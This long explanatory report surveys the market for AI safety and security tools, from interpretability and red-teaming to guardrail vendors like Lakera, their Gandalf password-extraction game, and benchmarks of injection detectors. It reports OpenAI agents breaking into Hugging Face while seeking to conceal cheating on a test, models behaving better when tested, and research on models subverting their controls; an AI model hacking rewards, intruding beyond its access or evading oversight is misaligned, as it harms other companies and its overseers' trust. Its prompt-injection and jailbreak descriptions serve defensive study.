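# For-profit AI safety startups and the market for safety tools

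## What AI safety companies sell, and who buys it

AI safety companies sell tools and services meant to make artificial intelligence systems less likely to do harm. Some examine the inside of a model, the trained neural network that turns an input into an answer. Others attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its faults, or supply software that filters its inputs and outputs. Still others audit, certify or insure AI systems. The customers are mainly ordinary businesses that build products on rented models, and the frontier labs that make those models. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose models. Nonprofit groups do some of the same work without selling it, so one reason to study the companies is to see how having paying customers changes the work.

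### Safety, security and assurance

AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm that comes from the systems' own aims. AI security is work to protect AI systems and the companies using them from attackers and data leaks. AI assurance is testing, auditing, certifying or insuring AI systems so that others can rely on them.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety, which deals with accidents, from security, which deals with deliberate attacks. They use an example from computer networking. When Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line, she adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message, so that Bob can tell whether noise has garbled it. The checksum doesn't protect against an attacker, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. For that, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.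 The same distinction applies to AI systems. A self-driving car may drive safely under normal conditions but be open to remote hacking, while a medical system may guard its data well but give biased advice.

Some events involve both safety and security. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for a way to get away with cheating on a test, according to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026). The break-in was a security breach for Hugging Face and a safety failure for OpenAI, whose own system was the intruder. Safety also often depends on security, as Qi and colleagues point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024). If a thief can copy a well-behaved model, they may be able to strip out the good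 behaviour.

Assurance overlaps with both whenever an auditor finds a fault and the owner fixes it. But a lab can also fix a dangerous model without telling anyone, which gives outsiders no more reason to trust it than before. And a company can earn a certificate for orderly procedures without changing how its model behaves.

Names are a poor guide to this market, so it is more useful to ask what a customer hands over and what it gets back. In February 2025, for example, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, with a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In the same announcement, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the responsible minister promised that the institute's work would not change.

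### Five products

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. A customer provides access to a model's weights, the numbers set by training, and learns which internal patterns drive a given behaviour and sometimes how to change them. Goodfire, a San Francisco startup, sells an interpretability platform called Silico. Business customers pay $1,000 a month per user, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with the company's chief technology officer, while a project staffed by Goodfire's researchers can cost seven figures. Large customers can run Silico on their own machines without sending their weights elsewhere, according to the research firm Verdantix. Silico is of little use to businesses that rent closed models, because they can't access the weights.

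In red-teaming, the customer gives testers access to a working system and a description of what it must never do. The testers return a list of the attacks that succeeded, usually with advice on repairs. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the purpose as stress-testing particular safeguards in detail and producing data for later evaluations. A report that lists no successful attacks is weak evidence that the system is safe, because it shows only that these testers found none in the time they had.

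An evaluation is a repeatable test of what a model can do or tends to do, with results that the customer can compare across versions of the model. A simple evaluation needs only a connection to the model. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, received much more for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating lab provided its most capable internal models, their raw chains of thought (the working that a model writes out before it answers) and private information about how the lab used and monitored AI. Each lab received a private report and decided which of its confidential information METR could include in the public one.

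Guardrails are software that checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs and blocks those that break a policy. The customer routes its live traffic through the software, which checks many thousands of messages a day. One of the main threats it looks for is prompt injection, text hidden in material a model reads that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. Lakera, an early vendor, advertised protection against prompt injection, data loss and harmful content. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, by the research organisation Apart, listed Lakera under the same heading as Apollo Research, which was then planning tests for models that deceive their makers, although a buyer of one would have had little use for the other.

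A customer buying assurance gives the provider documents, test records, its employees' time and perhaps access to the model. In return, it gets an audit report, a certificate or an insurance policy that it can show to a third party.

### A bank launches an agent

Suppose a bank wants an agent to answer customers' questions, block lost cards and refund small charges. (The bank and its numbers are invented.) The bank rents the model from a frontier lab, so it controls the agent's instructions and permissions but not the underlying model.

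A few months before launch, the bank hires a red team. The testers find that the agent sometimes follows instructions hidden in a document a customer has uploaded, and that it can reveal another customer's balance. The bank limits the agent's access to the logged-in customer's account, and the testers try again. The bank also commissions an evaluation of 2,000 ordinary questions with known answers. It reruns the evaluation whenever the lab updates the model, because an update can undo an earlier fix.

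Once launched, a guardrail can block far more honest conversations than attacks. Suppose the bank's agent handles 50,000 conversations a day, ten of which are attacks, and the guardrail catches 90% of attacks but wrongly stops 1% of honest conversations. It then blocks about 509 conversations a day, and about 500 of those are with customers making ordinary requests, such as unblocking a card. The bank will be tempted to loosen the filter, which lets more attacks through. A guardrail vendor therefore has to compete at least as hard on avoiding false alarms as on catching attacks.

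*DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, from the British technology trade association techUK, reports that investors now require assurance evidence before they commit money and that procurement teams are beginning to write AI governance into contracts. A bank that hires an auditor to provide this evidence may be unable to answer questions about its model's training data, because the lab that built the model holds that information. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) names this kind of missing information as one of four barriers to the third-party assurance market.

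Quality is another barrier. When the roadmap came out in September 2025, none of the existing certifications of skill in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. The UK government also cited a finding by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may rely on metrics that could cause harm. UKAS has since been working on accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. That certificate would show that the bank has procedures for managing its AI, but not that its agent quotes the right interest rate.

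Insurance comes last. The insurer looks at the audit before deciding what to cover, as techUK says insurers have begun to do. A policy moves the cost of a failure from the bank to the insurer, but it makes failure less likely only if the insurer's conditions lead the bank to fix something.

Everything on this list protects the bank against its own losses, such as stolen money, claims and fines. No one had to ask whether the rented model might work against its own developers. The bank could not have found out or done much about it.

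### What a frontier lab needs

A lab owns the weights and the training data, and its staff use new models internally before the public sees them, which affects what is worth testing and when. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model, shortly before release, could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on the lab's own monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot judge by questioning a model. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

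Apollo proposes embedded assessment as the remedy, a review by outside researchers who work inside the lab with access to internal material. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced a pilot with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and the nonprofit Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls placed on them or on their successors, which is work that no bank would order. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) breaks this down into whether training encourages such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice.

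By contrast, OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but he is still glad of it.

The lab is both the customer and the subject of the inspection, and it sets the terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes some of them. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI may ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results on models that exist only inside the company. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In its earlier account of outside testing, OpenAI said that it offers to pay all its assessors, that some decline, and that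 no payment depends on the result. The contract excerpts published with that account let testers reuse their work for research, but not commercially, and only after OpenAI has approved the publication. The commercial restriction is an obstacle for startups that hope to turn what they learn inside a lab into a product for other customers.

Critics wanted the assessors to have more access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, on how the program falls short of that. She said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it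 expects to deepen the relationships. Von Arx and OpenAI may both be right, but assessors who dislike a lab's terms have few alternatives because there are only a handful of frontier labs, whereas a bank's auditor can look for another bank.

### Investors and the public benefit corporation

Sales rarely cover a young company's expenses in its first years, so many startups rely on venture capital, which is money invested for a share of ownership in the hope that a few companies will grow enormously. Startups raise it in rounds. The first sizeable one is the seed round, when investors usually judge the founders and their idea; Goodfire raised $7 million in its seed round. A Series A typically follows once there is a product and some sign of demand, and a Series B funds expansion. Goodfire raised $150 million in its Series B in February 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M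 in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

A valuation is the price of the whole company implied by what investors pay for their share. Goodfire's was $1.25 billion after the Series B, so the new money bought roughly 12% of the company. Investors get cash only at an exit, when the company is sold or listed on the stock market. In November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* revealed a possible exit at four times the February valuation. Goodfire turned it down, according to Mowshowitz's summary of the report, which meant its investors passed up that exit too.

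Goodfire is also a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company that Delaware introduced in August 2013. Directors of an ordinary corporation have traditionally had a duty to maximise value for stockholders, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013). Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a public benefit corporation's directors must instead balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in the company's certificate of incorporation.

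Few people can enforce this requirement. The directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to serve. Only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over how the directors strike the balance; in a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At Goodfire's February valuation, 2% is about $25 million of stock. Even if stockholders sue, the directors are protected if their decision was informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the benefit, but it need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it. The form therefore protects directors who want to put safety ahead of profit, but gives outsiders almost no way to make other directors do so.

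### Whose risk does the customer pay to reduce?

If neither investors nor the law can be relied on to hold a company to its purpose, much depends on its customers. A bank, for example, pays to avoid its own losses. But the harms that worry safety researchers most, such as a model that evades its developers' control or helps someone build a weapon, would fall largely on people who never bought anything. It is therefore unclear whether customers pay for the reductions in risk that matter most or only for those that protect themselves.

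Commercial demand and safety needs might coincide more often than this suggests. A lab whose agents break into another company has a problem of its own, and The Information describes OpenAI's leaders talking to Goodfire while their staff scrambled to understand the summer's breaches. A filter that a bank buys to prevent data leaks might one day stop an agent that goes wrong without any attacker's help. Whether this happens often enough to sustain a company can be judged from what each company set out to sell, what its customers bought, and what it was still selling after a few years of trying to please them.

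## Robust Intelligence and the model-monitoring firms before ChatGPT

The first companies to sell monitoring for AI systems appeared around 2018 and 2019, several years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Most of their customers had trained their own predictive models, which took facts about a person or a transaction and returned a number, such as the chance that a borrower would default. Homebrew, an investor in the monitoring company Arthur, gave mortgage approvals and life insurance rates as examples of what such models help decide. Faults in these models are easy to miss because a lender's website keeps working and applicants keep getting answers, while the bad loans don't turn up until a year later.

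### What the monitoring companies measured

WhyLabs, a Seattle startup, advertised monitoring for data drift, poor data quality, falling performance and bias. Arthur also sold explainability, which for a lender means being able to say why the model refused a particular applicant.

Drift is a difference between the data a model receives after launch and the data it was trained on. Credit analysts have long measured it with the population stability index. They divide a variable's range into bands and find each band's share of cases in the training data (*e*) and in the current data (*a*). They then add up (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a* / *e*) over all the bands, where ln is the natural logarithm. Any band whose share has risen or fallen adds a positive amount to the index, and the rest add nothing.

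Suppose a lender trained its credit model two years ago and now checks the incomes of this month's applicants. (The numbers are invented.)

| Annual income | Share in training data | Share this month | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30,000 | 20% | 35% | 0.0839 |
| $30,000 to $60,000 | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| $60,000 to $100,000 | 30% | 20% | 0.0405 |
| Over $100,000 | 10% | 5% | 0.0347 |
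| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.1591 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little has changed, one from 0.1 to 0.25 warrants a closer look, and anything higher means a large shift. The lender's index of 0.16 is in the middle range, so someone there should find out why poorer applicants are arriving.

The index shows that the applicants have changed, but it doesn't show whether the model has got worse. If the model learned well how people on low incomes repay, it may still predict accurately. The index is also the same if the two columns are swapped, so it can't distinguish a fall in incomes from a rise. And it can miss changes that affect repayment. If rents double, applicants on the same incomes have less left to repay a loan, and defaults will climb while the index for income stays at zero.

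Lenders used drift anyway because they could measure it the same day, whereas accuracy, the measure they wanted, takes much longer. Someone who borrows today may not default for eighteen months, and the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

The software also checked for bias by comparing results across groups. If a lender approved 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap would need explaining, but it wouldn't prove discrimination, because the two groups' debts might differ. One way to explain a single refusal is to change one input at a time and record how far the score moves. The lender can then tell an applicant that her existing debts counted against her but her job history did not. US law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, so banks had a use for these explanations even if they weren't worried about AI.

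### Robust Intelligence looks for customers

Yaron Singer, a Harvard computer scientist, founded Robust Intelligence in 2019 with Kojin Oshiba, who had taken his graduate seminar as an undergraduate. The fullest account of the company is Warner's *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, a friendly profile on the website of Sequoia Capital, the company's first investor. Singer had worried since his doctoral work that algorithms treat a model's predictions as if they were measurements. A route-planning app, for example, uses a model to predict the travel time on each street, and then an algorithm picks the fastest route based on those predictions. If the predictions are wrong, even a flawless algorithm can pick a bad route.

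Few companies shared the worry. In late 2019 JPMorgan Chase turned down a pilot after one of its engineers concluded that the bank didn't need the product. Robust made its first sale in September 2020, to the travel company Expedia, which used models to predict whether a customer would book a room or a flight. At that point Robust had only a realistic mock-up of its product. Expedia's vice president of data science was also interested in quality assurance, perhaps more than in security. He had many excellent researchers who were weak at coding, and he wanted to find the faults in their models.

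Three months before the delivery date, seven of Robust Intelligence's twelve employees left, discouraged that a year and a half of work had won only one customer. Global Venturing's *Robust Intelligence grasps $14m* lists ten clients at the time the company first announced its funding, so most of the ten were perhaps trial users.

By December 2021, Robust Intelligence had PayPal as a customer and a new $30 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tiger Global leads $30M round for AI reliability startup Robust Intelligence* (2021). That brought its total funding to $44 million. Before launch, its software stress-tested a model with awkward inputs, such as missing fields or values far outside the normal range, to see where its predictions failed. After launch, according to Shulman's *The Israeli Harvard professor who raised $30 million from Tiger Global* (2021), an "AI firewall"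 screened incoming data and blocked anything that would cause errors. Unlike a drift report, which summarizes past inputs, the firewall acted on each input as it arrived. The company advertised that a data scientist could install the firewall with a single line of code.

### Why language models were different

In January 2023 Robust was about to sign a seven-figure, multi-year contract with a large consulting firm. Then the firm's chief executive returned from the World Economic Forum in Davos, where large language models had dominated the conversation, and asked whether Robust's product was still relevant. Other customers also paused their spending. According to Warner, Singer realised that he could lose all of them.

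The customers had good reason to hesitate. The population stability index needs bands, and text doesn't fall into bands the way incomes do. Software can convert text into lists of numbers and measure drift in those, but in the case of the invented bank's customer-service agent, a shift may only mean that people have started asking about a new credit card.

Accuracy is harder still to measure. A loan ends in repayment or default, which settles whether the model's prediction was right. A question about a disputed charge has dozens of acceptable answers, and usually nothing happens later to show whether the agent gave a good one. A person or a second model has to grade the answers, and both make mistakes. NAND Research's *Dynatrace Acquires Arize* (2026) lists the new problems a monitoring product has to catch, including hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), poor output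 and changes in the model's behaviour.

A lender that owns its credit model can retrain it on recent applicants when it drifts. A bank whose agent runs on another company's model can't do that, and it has no training data to compare with current traffic. It can rewrite the agent's instructions, change suppliers or block a bad answer. Once the agent has written a reply containing another customer's balance, only blocking helps, and the check has to take a fraction of a second, so a monthly report would come too late.

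The old measures were still valid for credit models, which lenders kept using. But the new budgets were for language models, and the monitoring companies' products pointed to fixes that customers couldn't make to those models.

### Five companies change their products

Robust had an advantage because it already sold a product that sat in front of a model and blocked things. Oshiba and two engineers set out to build a firewall for language models in six weeks, with a new version every six weeks after that. Within six months the whole company was working on it. The first paying customer was a Fortune 100 company that Singer met at a Cisco conference. In a pilot, Robust found major weaknesses in the customer's system, and the customer extended its contract. Robust also found that companies were creating new security risks when they fine-tuned models, which means training ready-made models further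 for their own purposes.

Cisco, the networking company, had already invested in Robust, as SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024) noted. Cisco announced on 26 August 2024 that it would buy the company, and it completed the purchase that October. It didn't disclose the price, but Warner puts it at $400 million and says Singer had three other offers. A September 2024 headline on Calcalist's topic page *Robust Intelligence* gives the same figure.

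Cisco's accounts suggest that shareholders received much less than $400 million. Cisco (2025) reported a total purchase price of $259 million for all the acquisitions it completed in the half-year to 25 January 2025, including Robust Intelligence. If the $400 million figure is right, at least $141 million of it took some other form, most likely pay that employees receive only if they stay, which Cisco records separately.

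TruEra, founded in 2019, grew out of six years of research at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Ghoshal. It extended its tools from predictive models to applications built on language models. In May 2024 the data company Snowflake said it would acquire "certain technology assets" from TruEra and hire key employees. At least 37 people moved to Snowflake, including the three founders. VentureBeat's *Snowflake acquires TruEra to deliver LLM observability inside Data Cloud* reported that the terms of the deal were undisclosed. TruEra had raised about $43 million. Snowflake promised to keep TruLens, one of TruEra's tools, open source.

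WhyLabs began with software that summarised a dataset as a statistical profile, so that a customer could track its data without storing the raw records. For language models it built LangKit, which, according to Cankurt's *WhyLabs*, checks prompts and responses for signs of unsafe, irrelevant or poor text. Apple never announced its deal with the company, but GeekWire found the details in a European Commission notice dated January 2025 and reported them in *Founders at Seattle startup WhyLabs join Apple following under-the-radar acquisition*. Apple acquired a non-exclusive licence to WhyLabs' intellectual property and the right to hire certain employees. It evidently wanted the people, since it didn't pay to keep the technology from anyone else. After the deal, WhyLabs shut down and released its platform as open source.

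The other two stayed independent. Arthur raised $42 million in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. It later open-sourced its monitoring engine, which works with third-party models such as GPT and Claude as well as older predictive models, according to Dataconomy. Arthur says that in 2025 it moved from monitoring models to governing agents.

Fiddler, founded in 2018, made a similar move. Fiddler AI's *Fiddler Raises $30M Series C to Deliver the First Control Plane* (2026) announced $30 million for a "control plane", a central place where a business can watch its agents and enforce rules on them. The company's software detects risks in about a tenth of a second, according to BriefGlance's *Fiddler AI Raises $30M to Build the Control Plane for Enterprise AI* (2026), which is fast enough to stop an answer before a customer reads it. Investors were still willing to back the company,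 but the January 2026 round was slightly smaller than the $32 million that Parsers VC, a funding database, lists for Fiddler in June 2021, before the boom.

### What the sale prices suggest about demand

None of the five appears to have published its revenue. BriefGlance reports that Fiddler's revenue grew 400% in eighteen months, but that could mean from $1 million to $5 million or from $10 million to $50 million. The sale prices are better evidence, though there are very few of them.

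Together the five companies raised more than $250 million. Robust is the only one with a reported sale price, $400 million, which is about nine times what it had raised. By the time Cisco bought it, though, Robust was selling protection against attacks and leaks and had largely dropped the quality checks that first attracted Expedia. Snowflake and Apple mainly acquired staff and technology. Buyers usually also want the customer contracts when subscriptions are selling well, so these two deals suggest that monitoring alone was not selling especially well up to 2024.

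Perhaps these companies were early. Arize, a competitor that also monitors both predictive and language models, did much better by selling later. Dynatrace (2026), which sells monitoring for ordinary software, agreed on 13 August to buy Arize for $915 million. CFOtech UK reports that about $815 million is in cash and that Dynatrace expects Arize to add two percentage points to the growth of its annual recurring revenue. On a base of roughly $2 billion, that would be about $40 million a year, which makes the price more than twenty times Arize's sales. Dynatrace was paying for expected growth rather than a large existing business, but such a high price is still evidence of demand for the product.

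Even so, Arize's tools will become part of a larger product, just as Robust's did. The buyers, Cisco and Snowflake, can add monitoring to existing contracts because Cisco's equipment already carries its customers' traffic and Snowflake already stores its customers' data. A startup has to persuade the same customers to approve a new supplier and give it access to sensitive records. Singer's own reason for selling was that language models were spreading faster than his company could grow.

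Since then, Cisco has found demand mostly for security. Robust's technology is now at the core of Cisco's AI Defense product, and other security companies have bought similar startups. In April 2026 Cisco agreed to buy another one, Galileo, which sells what it calls a hallucination firewall. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a product that blocks malicious prompts and keeps sensitive business data out of a model's responses, although the name suggests a check on whether answers are true.

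## Lakera and the guardrail vendors bought by security companies

Cisco was one of many security companies that bought AI startups. In September 2025 Check Point, an Israeli company best known for its network firewalls, agreed to buy Lakera, one of the early guardrail vendors. AI specialists from Google and Meta founded Lakera in 2021, according to Globes' *Check Point buys Swiss AI security co Lakera*. At the time of the sale it had 70 employees in Zurich and San Francisco.

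### A game that collects attacks

Lakera is also known for Gandalf, a free online game that it says began as a project at a company hackathon. The player tries to talk a language model into revealing a password. On the first level, the model has no instruction to keep the password secret. Later levels add such an instruction, a search for forbidden words, or a second model that checks the conversation.

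*Gandalf the Red*, by Lakera researchers Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), reports that more than a million people had played Gandalf since May 2023, sending over 40 million prompts and password guesses. This is unusually good data for training attack detectors. Normally someone has to judge whether an attack worked, but a Gandalf player who enters the right password has shown that it did. Players also see what failed and try something else, as real attackers do. In July 2024, when Lakera raised $20 million, its chief executive, David Haber, told Fortune (2024) that the game gave the company a unique advantage in tracking threats.

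In October and November 2024 the company ran a randomised version of the game. It assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three kinds of application, and shuffled the order of the middle levels to compare the defences fairly. About 15,000 players sent 279,675 prompts. The defences caught different attacks. When the researchers replayed players' last prompts against three of them, only 14.5% of the prompts were blocked by all three. Combining the defences worked much better. Between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who reached the combined level beat it, depending on the application. Narrow applications were also easier to defend. Against GPT-3.5, players beat an average of 1.95 levels when the model was an open-ended chatbot and 1.27 when it could only summarise text.

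Strong defences also get in the way of honest users, so Pfister and colleagues score a defence as

*V* = (1 − λ)*Q* + λ*R*,

where *Q* is the share of attackers who fail, *R* is the share of honest sessions that finish without a block, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the developer gives to honest users. A filter that blocks everything has a perfect *Q* and an *R* of zero. Even *R* misses some of the cost. Long instructions about keeping the password secret made the models' answers to ordinary questions noticeably shorter, although nothing had blocked them.

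### How a guardrail works

The invented bank could put Lakera's guardrail around its customer-service agent. When a customer types a message, the bank's application passes it to the rented model, then sends both the message and the reply to the guardrail before showing the reply. Check Point's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* recommends this order because a single request then covers the whole exchange. Some of Lakera's customers also screen the message before the model receives it. That saves the cost of answering an attack and keeps private data away from the model's owner, but the user waits longer.

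The guardrail then runs one or more classifiers on the text. Engineers train a classifier on many examples labeled, for instance, "attack" or "harmless", until it can score new text. The score is usually a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability of an attack. If a document is too long for the classifier, the software can split it into pieces, score each one and keep the highest score.

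A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold. If a message scores 0.7, a threshold of 0.5 flags it and a threshold of 0.9 lets it through. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also stops more honest users. Unless the classifier separates the two perfectly, any threshold will miss some attacks or stop some honest users. Check Point's *Policies* lists four levels, from "lenient", with very few false alarms, to "paranoid", the default, with very few missed attacks. Customers can first run the guardrail in a mode that records detections without enforcing them. Check Point considers about 6,000 representative samples enough to tune the detectors and reduce false alarms.

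Finally, the guardrail returns a yes or no to the bank's application, which might then withhold the reply, ask the customer to confirm the request, or just make a note for the security team.

ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* reports that Lakera's guardrail adds less than 50 milliseconds of delay and has a detection rate above 98%. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) measured an average delay of 210 milliseconds from a server in the United States, but that includes the trip across the network, which may explain much of the difference. Either delay is small compared with the seconds a chatbot often takes to answer. Almost all the general-purpose language models tested as filters in *BELLS-O* were slower, taking more than half a second.

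### Why most alarms are false

Because attacks are rare, the bank's guardrail mostly stopped honest customers, and a somewhat better filter has the same problem. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 prompts, of which 1,000 are attacks. The filter catches 95% of the attacks, which is 950, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,000 prompts, which is 9,990. Only about 9% of its 10,940 alarms are real attacks.

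In general, if *p* is the share of prompts that are attacks, *d* the share of attacks that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless prompts that it flags, then the share of alarms that are real is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When attacks are rare (*p* is small), the share of alarms that are real depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, *f*. Catching every attack would raise that share from 8.7% to only 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

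How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If the customer only has to rephrase a question, 9,990 false alarms in a million prompts may be tolerable. If an employee spends a minute reviewing each alarm, the reviews take about 182 hours, including about 166 hours on harmless messages.

Test sets can hide the problem because they contain so many attacks. Waibl and colleagues tested filters for harmful requests on 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. On those prompts, the filter in the example would correctly flag 1,045 harmful prompts and wrongly flag three harmless ones, so it would look nearly perfect. A buyer should therefore ask for the false-alarm rate by itself, measured on traffic like its own.

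### What independent tests found

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested five guardrails then on the market, including Lakera's, against general-purpose models. The test set had 990 prompts, from harmless to clearly harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions of them. The general-purpose models were given only a simple request to classify each prompt as harmful or not, and the best of them beat every specialised product. Lakera caught about two thirds of the undisguised harmful requests, and GPT-4 caught about 85%. LLM Guard, from the startup Protect AI, caught almost none.

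The comparison was somewhat unfair to LLM Guard, because a detector built to recognise the wording of an attack is not designed to flag a plain question about making a bomb. LLM Guard did far better on the disguised requests. But its poor results on plain ones would have surprised a customer who bought it as general protection against misuse. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) found that guardrails built on language models generally caught more attacks than other kinds but also raised more false alarms.

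In June 2026, Waibl and colleagues published a larger test, which compared 33 systems from 17 developers on detection, false alarms, delay and cost. By then, specialised products had caught up on plain harmful requests. The best specialised filter, Alibaba's free Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of harmful requests and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. Specialised filters as a group were about five times faster than general-purpose models.

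Two dedicated detectors caught far more prompt injections than any general-purpose model did. The last column below applies their measured rates to a service where one prompt in a thousand is an attack.

| System | Attacks caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard, default setting | 95.6% | 14.4% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard, a free detector | 92.1% | 0.3% | 24% |
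| gpt-oss-120b, the best general-purpose model | 69.2% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The general-purpose models were at a disadvantage because they were instructed to check for harm, with no mention of injection. Many of Lakera's false alarms probably came from its default setting, which is the strictest of four levels according to Check Point's documentation. Lakera advertises a much lower false-alarm rate of 0.1% to 0.2%. According to *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a competing product, that figure comes from Lakera's own benchmark, after the company had tuned the product for individual customers. A bank that tunes the guardrail carefully should get a rate below 14.4%, but it can't know how far below until it tries.

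Lakera's results were more extreme on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to make a model ignore its own rules. The guardrail caught 95.3% of the harmful ones but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests with similar wording. Waibl and colleagues count the flagged harmless requests as errors. A bank might not mind these errors, since few of its customers word their questions like jailbreaks, but they would be more of a nuisance for a company whose users write fiction or study security.

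Even an independent test can favour a product by accident. In an early run by Waibl and colleagues, a small model from the French company Mistral came first by a wide margin, with about 97%. Another Mistral model had written some of the test prompts, and the winner was apparently detecting its style. After the researchers reworded those prompts, its score fell to 94%.

### Why agents are harder to protect

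A chatbot mostly reads what its user types, but an agent also reads emails, web pages, calendar entries and database records, any of which an outsider may have written. An agent can also do more damage, because it can send money or forward files, while a chatbot can only give a bad answer. Check Point therefore advises customers to screen every step, including the agent's requests to its tools, the tools' responses and the tools' descriptions. With one check before and one after each step, the delay that Waibl and colleagues measured would add up to more than eight seconds over twenty steps.

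The text also differs, because tools return lists, records and short confirmations that look little like the prompts most detectors were trained on. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen detectors, all open models and none of them a commercial service, on simulated agent tasks from AgentDojo, which covers office work, travel, banking and messaging, and τ-bench, which covers customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu replayed the correct tool calls without any AI model, so the outputs were certain to be harmless, and then planted attacks in copies of them. In one banking task, PIGuard gave the highest possible attack score to a tool's harmless confirmation that it had updated a password.

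PIGuard generally did badly here, despite its excellent results in the earlier test. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless text, it caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark that hides them in emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data had included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. The best detector, from Horizon-Labs, had been trained on other data that resembled what agents read, and it caught 82.2% of the attacks in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench. Liu also found that PIGuard's training data had included 53 of the 62 attacks used in τ-bench, as short prompts, but that it caught those no more often than the other nine. A detector apparently has to be trained on attacks placed in the kind of text where they will appear.

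This casts some doubt on how useful Gandalf's millions of prompts are for protecting agents. The prompts come mostly from people trying to get a password out of a chatbot, and they are very different from a sentence hidden in a product listing. Liu didn't test Lakera, though, and the company may have added other training data.

False alarms also accumulate over a task. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless tool outputs, and the errors are independent, its chance of interrupting a harmless task with *n* outputs is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. At a 1% error rate, a task with twenty outputs has an 18% chance of being interrupted. At its usual threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, enough to stop 59.8% of the tasks. Protect AI's widely used free detector would have stopped 69.1%. However, four of the fifteen detectors kept false alarms near zero on both sets of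 tasks and still caught more than half of the attacks.

*ToolSafe* (2026) found a similar weakness in guardrails that check an agent's actions. Most recognised a dangerous action when the user had asked for it, but did much worse when the request came from injected text. Many also flagged harmless actions once injected text had appeared. Attackers who adapt to a particular defence succeed much more often than any of these fixed test sets suggest.

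### Why security companies bought instead of building

Calcalist's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* describes a wave of such purchases. Check Point bought Cyata in early 2026, and the other purchases in the table date from 2025.

| Startup | Buyer | Buyer's main business |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Firewalls and cloud security |
| Apex | Tenable | Finding weaknesses in company networks |
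| Invariant Labs | Snyk | Checking software code for flaws |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | Protecting laptops and servers |
| Aim | Cato Networks | Secure company networks |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Managing traffic to applications |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | Protecting laptops and servers |
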